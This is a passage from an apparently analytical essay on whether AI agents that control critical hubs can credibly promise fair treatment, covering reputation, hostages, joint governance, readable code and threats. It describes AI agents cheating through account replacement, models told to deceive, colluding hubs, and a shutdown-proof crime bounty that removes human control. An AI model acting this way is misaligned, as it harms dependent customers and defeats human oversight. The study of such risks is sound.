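|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.67 | 3 months |
| 3 months | 0.87 | 8 months |
| 12 months | 0.967 | 2.5 years |
| 4 years | 0.992 | 10 years |

The longer a customer would take to leave, the less reliable the promise is and the more the customer needs it. The promise is also reliable only if the business has no known end date, for the same reason that Salib and Goldstein's trades had to be open-ended.

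A holder with many customers might keep its word to one to avoid frightening the others. This works only if they can recognise a holder that has cheated before. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest agent ran up to nine of the twelve seller accounts. When an account's rating fell below 0.3, the agent replaced it with a new one, which started at 0.8. Buyers still avoided most of the bad cars, and with nine dishonest accounts the agent took only 10 to 17 per cent of sales revenue. A payment service that consists only of software could also change its identity to hide its record, but the owner of a power station could hardly do so.

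Experiments suggest that current models do not return trust without some mechanism to support cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models on several games, including a Trust Game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. If the second player shares, each gets 10. If it keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. When the models played such games only once, they all acted selfishly throughout. Cooperation increased when they played a game repeatedly with the same partner, but fell sharply when partners changed.

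Contracts and trusted mediators worked best. If a contract made the second player pay the investor 11 for keeping the returns, that player would be left with 9 and would do better to share. But the experiment's software enforced every contract, and a hub's customers have to enforce theirs some other way.

### Hostages and shared control

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson compared some business arrangements to the old practice of exchanging hostages. A party hands over something it will lose if it breaks its promise. If the payment customer could leave within a month, the holder could gain an extra 40 by squeezing it, so a deposit worth more than 40 would deter the holder. If leaving took a year, the extra gain would be 480, and a holder that cared little about later business would have to deposit at least that much. Neither side can use the deposited money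 for anything else.

But whoever holds the deposit may invent a breach to keep it. Williamson's answer was to choose a hostage that matters to the giver but is worth little to the recipient. Each side can also give the other a hostage. He described Canadian oil companies that supplied each other with petrol in different regions, so a company that cut off its partner in one region risked losing its own supply in another. A compute agent and an energy agent could do the same by each running something essential for the other. If one later built its own supply, though, the other would be exposed.

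Under joint governance, no single party can decide on its own to squeeze the others. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries signed the treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community. French steelmakers needed coal from Germany's Ruhr region, and France feared that Germany would use its heavy industry to rearm. The treaty set up a High Authority, independent of the governments, which could fine companies that charged buyers in other member states unfair prices, and a court heard appeals. West Germany gained too, because the Community replaced a body through which the occupying powers had decided how much Ruhr coal West Germany must export.

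The arrangement required every member to give up some control over its own industry. It proved weak in 1959, when mines were producing more coal than they could sell. The High Authority asked for emergency powers to limit output, but the governments refused and dealt with their own mines instead. The members stayed at peace, but American troops and a common fear of the Soviet Union would also have encouraged that. Joint governance also binds only the members. The banks that owned SWIFT had set it up so that no single bank would control it, but this did not protect it from the US Treasury.

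### Second suppliers and duties to serve

A holder can make its promise more believable by making it easier for customers to leave. In the early 1980s IBM wanted more than one source for the Intel processors in its personal computers, and Intel licensed its rival AMD to make them. In the payment example, a second supplier that cut the time needed to leave from a year to a month would greatly reduce the holder's temptation to squeeze its customers. The holder would then need to expect only three months of future business to keep its promise, instead of two and a half years.

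Somebody has to pay for the second supplier's spare capacity, and the holder may stop cooperating once customers are committed. By the time Intel introduced its 386 processor in 1985, much software ran only on Intel's designs. Intel did not share the 386 design, and AMD did not sell its own version until 1991, after years of legal dispute. A second supplier also helps little if it depends on the same chipmaker or power grid as the first.

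The law can instead require a hub to serve everyone on equal terms. In the early twentieth century, a group of railway companies controlled the bridges and terminals that any railway needed to cross the Mississippi at St Louis. In 1912 the US Supreme Court let the group keep these facilities but ordered it to admit other railways on reasonable terms.

Such a duty stops the hub from threatening to exclude a single trader, the threat that would lose it the least business. In the earlier example of a settlement hub with 100 traders, excluding one trader lost the hub 2 per cent of its volume. If it had to serve everyone or no one, excluding one trader would mean excluding all of them and losing all its volume. But it could still raise the price for everyone, so the duty usually needs a price limit as well.

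Enforcing the duty requires inspectors, who may miss subtle discrimination such as slower repairs or longer waits for new capacity. The duty also gives little protection against the state that enforces it. SWIFT had a duty to give open access, but it still disconnected Iranian banks when EU law required it to.

### Promises that others can read

Software agents might bind themselves in a way that states cannot, by letting others read the code that will decide what they do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this could support cooperation. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts, and both submit this one:

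1. Compare the other program's text with this program's text.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player that submitted a different program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

The arrangement is fragile because adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyse a sturdier program that cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two of these programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to be stuck waiting for the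 other. Such results are hard to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that some designs that look certain to defect against each other cooperate instead, and argues that game theory is still poorly equipped to study them.

A hub's customers need to be able to read its code and to know that nobody can change it. A program equilibrium assumes that the program they read is the one that runs, but the hub holder's temptation is to replace that program later. The owner of an agent in use in 2026 can change the agent's code, so the code cannot bind the owner.

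A smart contract that capped the fee at 20 would come closer. Normally nobody can alter a smart contract, but Marino and Juels acknowledge exceptions. Some contracts contain "escape hatches", and Ethereum users have reversed the blockchain's history at least once. A smart contract also cannot keep a power station running, but it could hold the owner's deposit and destroy it if a trusted meter reported a cutoff. Destroying the deposit instead of paying it to the customer would follow Williamson's advice, because the customer would gain nothing by faking a breach.

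Customers also have to understand the code they read. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could predict if each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, even when the researchers had removed comments and revealing names. Newer models would probably do better, but a real hub's code would be much longer, and its holder might write it to mislead. A 12 per cent error rate might be acceptable to a customer choosing a payment service, but not to one that would stop running if it chose the wrong power supplier.

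Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other. Models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. But in a simulation of long-run competition in the prisoner's dilemma, a population of deceivers was as stable as a population of cooperators.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studied a situation closer to that of a hub. One party has all the power, and it reads the other's written strategy before either splitting 60 units of money evenly or keeping it all. Strategies that shared with cooperators and kept everything when paired with exploiters did best, partly because each additional unit was worth less to the players than the last. A player therefore gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. If the players had valued money in proportion to the amount, the gain and the loss would have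 been equal. Every strategy also played both roles. A hub holder that never needs anything from its customers would only lose by sharing, but a payment processor that rents computers from one of them would have a reason to be known as fair.

### Threats that others can believe

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that commitments conditional on others' actions can support precise promises or threats. A program that can guarantee "I will keep supplying you if you pay 20" can also guarantee "I will cut you off unless you pay 59."

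In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use". Ransomware, for example, works better if victims believe the attacker will restore their data once they pay. Hammond and colleagues also expect AI systems to create new means of coercion, such as hacking a rival agent to limit its resources.

A threat may be believable only if nobody can call it off, which gives its maker a reason to remove people from the decision. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders could no longer give the order. Relying on automated systems also risks mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. Marino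 and Juels describe an extreme case in which an agent puts a bounty for a crime into a smart contract, where it could still attract takers after the agent is shut down. A hub holder could threaten a departing customer with a bounty for cyberattacks, and its owner could not cancel the threat by replacing the agent.

The squeeze in the payment example also relied on commitment. The dependent customer would have 40 without the hub and 100 with it, so the two sides have 60 to divide. If the holder demands all of it, the customer can answer that the holder will get nothing if they fail to agree. The result depends on who can make a demand that it cannot later reduce:

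| Who can bind itself first | Holder gets | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, and they split the 60 evenly | 30 | 70 |
| The holder | Just under 60 | Just over 40 |
| The customer | Just over 0 | Just under 100 |
| Both at once, to incompatible demands | 0 | 40 |

The last row is what Hammond and colleagues call a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does and both end up worse off.

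A holder that can't make firm threats can thus find it easier to keep a promise. If the customer needs a year to leave, and a squeeze without firm threats would bring the holder 30 a month instead of 60, the holder keeps its promise as long as it expects about 11 months of business. With firm threats, it would need to expect two and a half years.

Readable code does not determine who benefits, either. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), program equilibria can support any feasible outcome that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself alone. Before the customer gives up its own system, it can guarantee itself 60, so a stable deal could set any fee below 40. Afterwards it can guarantee itself only 40, so the fee could be anything below 60.

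In prisoner's dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. But they were studying cooperation as a model of collusion. Two payment hubs that could read each other's code might agree to exploit their customers, and having a second supplier would then not protect those customers.

### Restraint or leverage

Whether a hub holder that becomes better able to bind itself will show more restraint depends first on when this happens. While customers can still choose whether to rely on the hub, binding itself to a high fee drives them away, so the holder has a reason to bind itself to a moderate one. Once they depend on the hub, it gains more from binding itself to a threat.

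How much a holder gains from binding itself also depends on whether its customers can do the same. A holder with 100 customers already has a reason to stand firm against any one of them, because the others would ask for the same concession. A customer's refusal is harder to believe, since giving in usually hurts it less than being cut off. The customer might therefore gain more than the holder if both could commit equally well. But they are unlikely to be equally able to commit. For example, a cloud host may be able to read its customers' software, and so could find out which of them would give in, while they cannot see the host's.

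A hub holder's incentive to make its threats credible depends heavily on how the threatened agent responds to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes prompts that instruct an agent never to give in to threats that are not credible and always to give in to highly effective ones. A holder that knew of this policy would have a strong reason to make its threats credible. An agent that verifiably refused all threats would remove that reason, but it would suffer badly if a holder carried one out anyway.

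A surrogate goal can reduce that damage. The agent treats a harmless loss as seriously as a loss its principal cares about, so others can threaten the harmless one instead. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) develops a related idea, in which the parties agree beforehand to play a game with the same structure as the original but better outcomes for everyone. A hub and its customer might replace a year's cutoff with a week's suspension and otherwise bargain as before. Failed negotiations would then do less harm, but the holder would keep its advantage.

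A hub holder could better favour promises over threats by making it harder to cut a customer off than to reconnect it. Marino and Juels suggest requiring several signatures before an agent can use its funds. A hub could similarly require several independent parties to approve an exclusion but let any one of them reverse it. Any one party could then cancel a threat but could not break the promise of service alone. However, a fraudulent or dangerous customer would stay connected while the parties decided. The rule would also work only if the holder could not bypass it by switching off the machines.

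Three variants of Tewolde and colleagues' Trust Game could test how much the timing of contracts matters. In the first, both players could propose binding contracts before the investor committed its money. In the second, they could propose them only afterwards, when the investor could no longer withdraw. The third would have no contracts. If the other player shared more in both variants with contracts than in the one without, better commitment would favour restraint even among parties that already depend on each other. If it shared more when contracts came first but used later contracts to demand almost everything, a hub's customers would be safe only if they secured a binding promise before joining.
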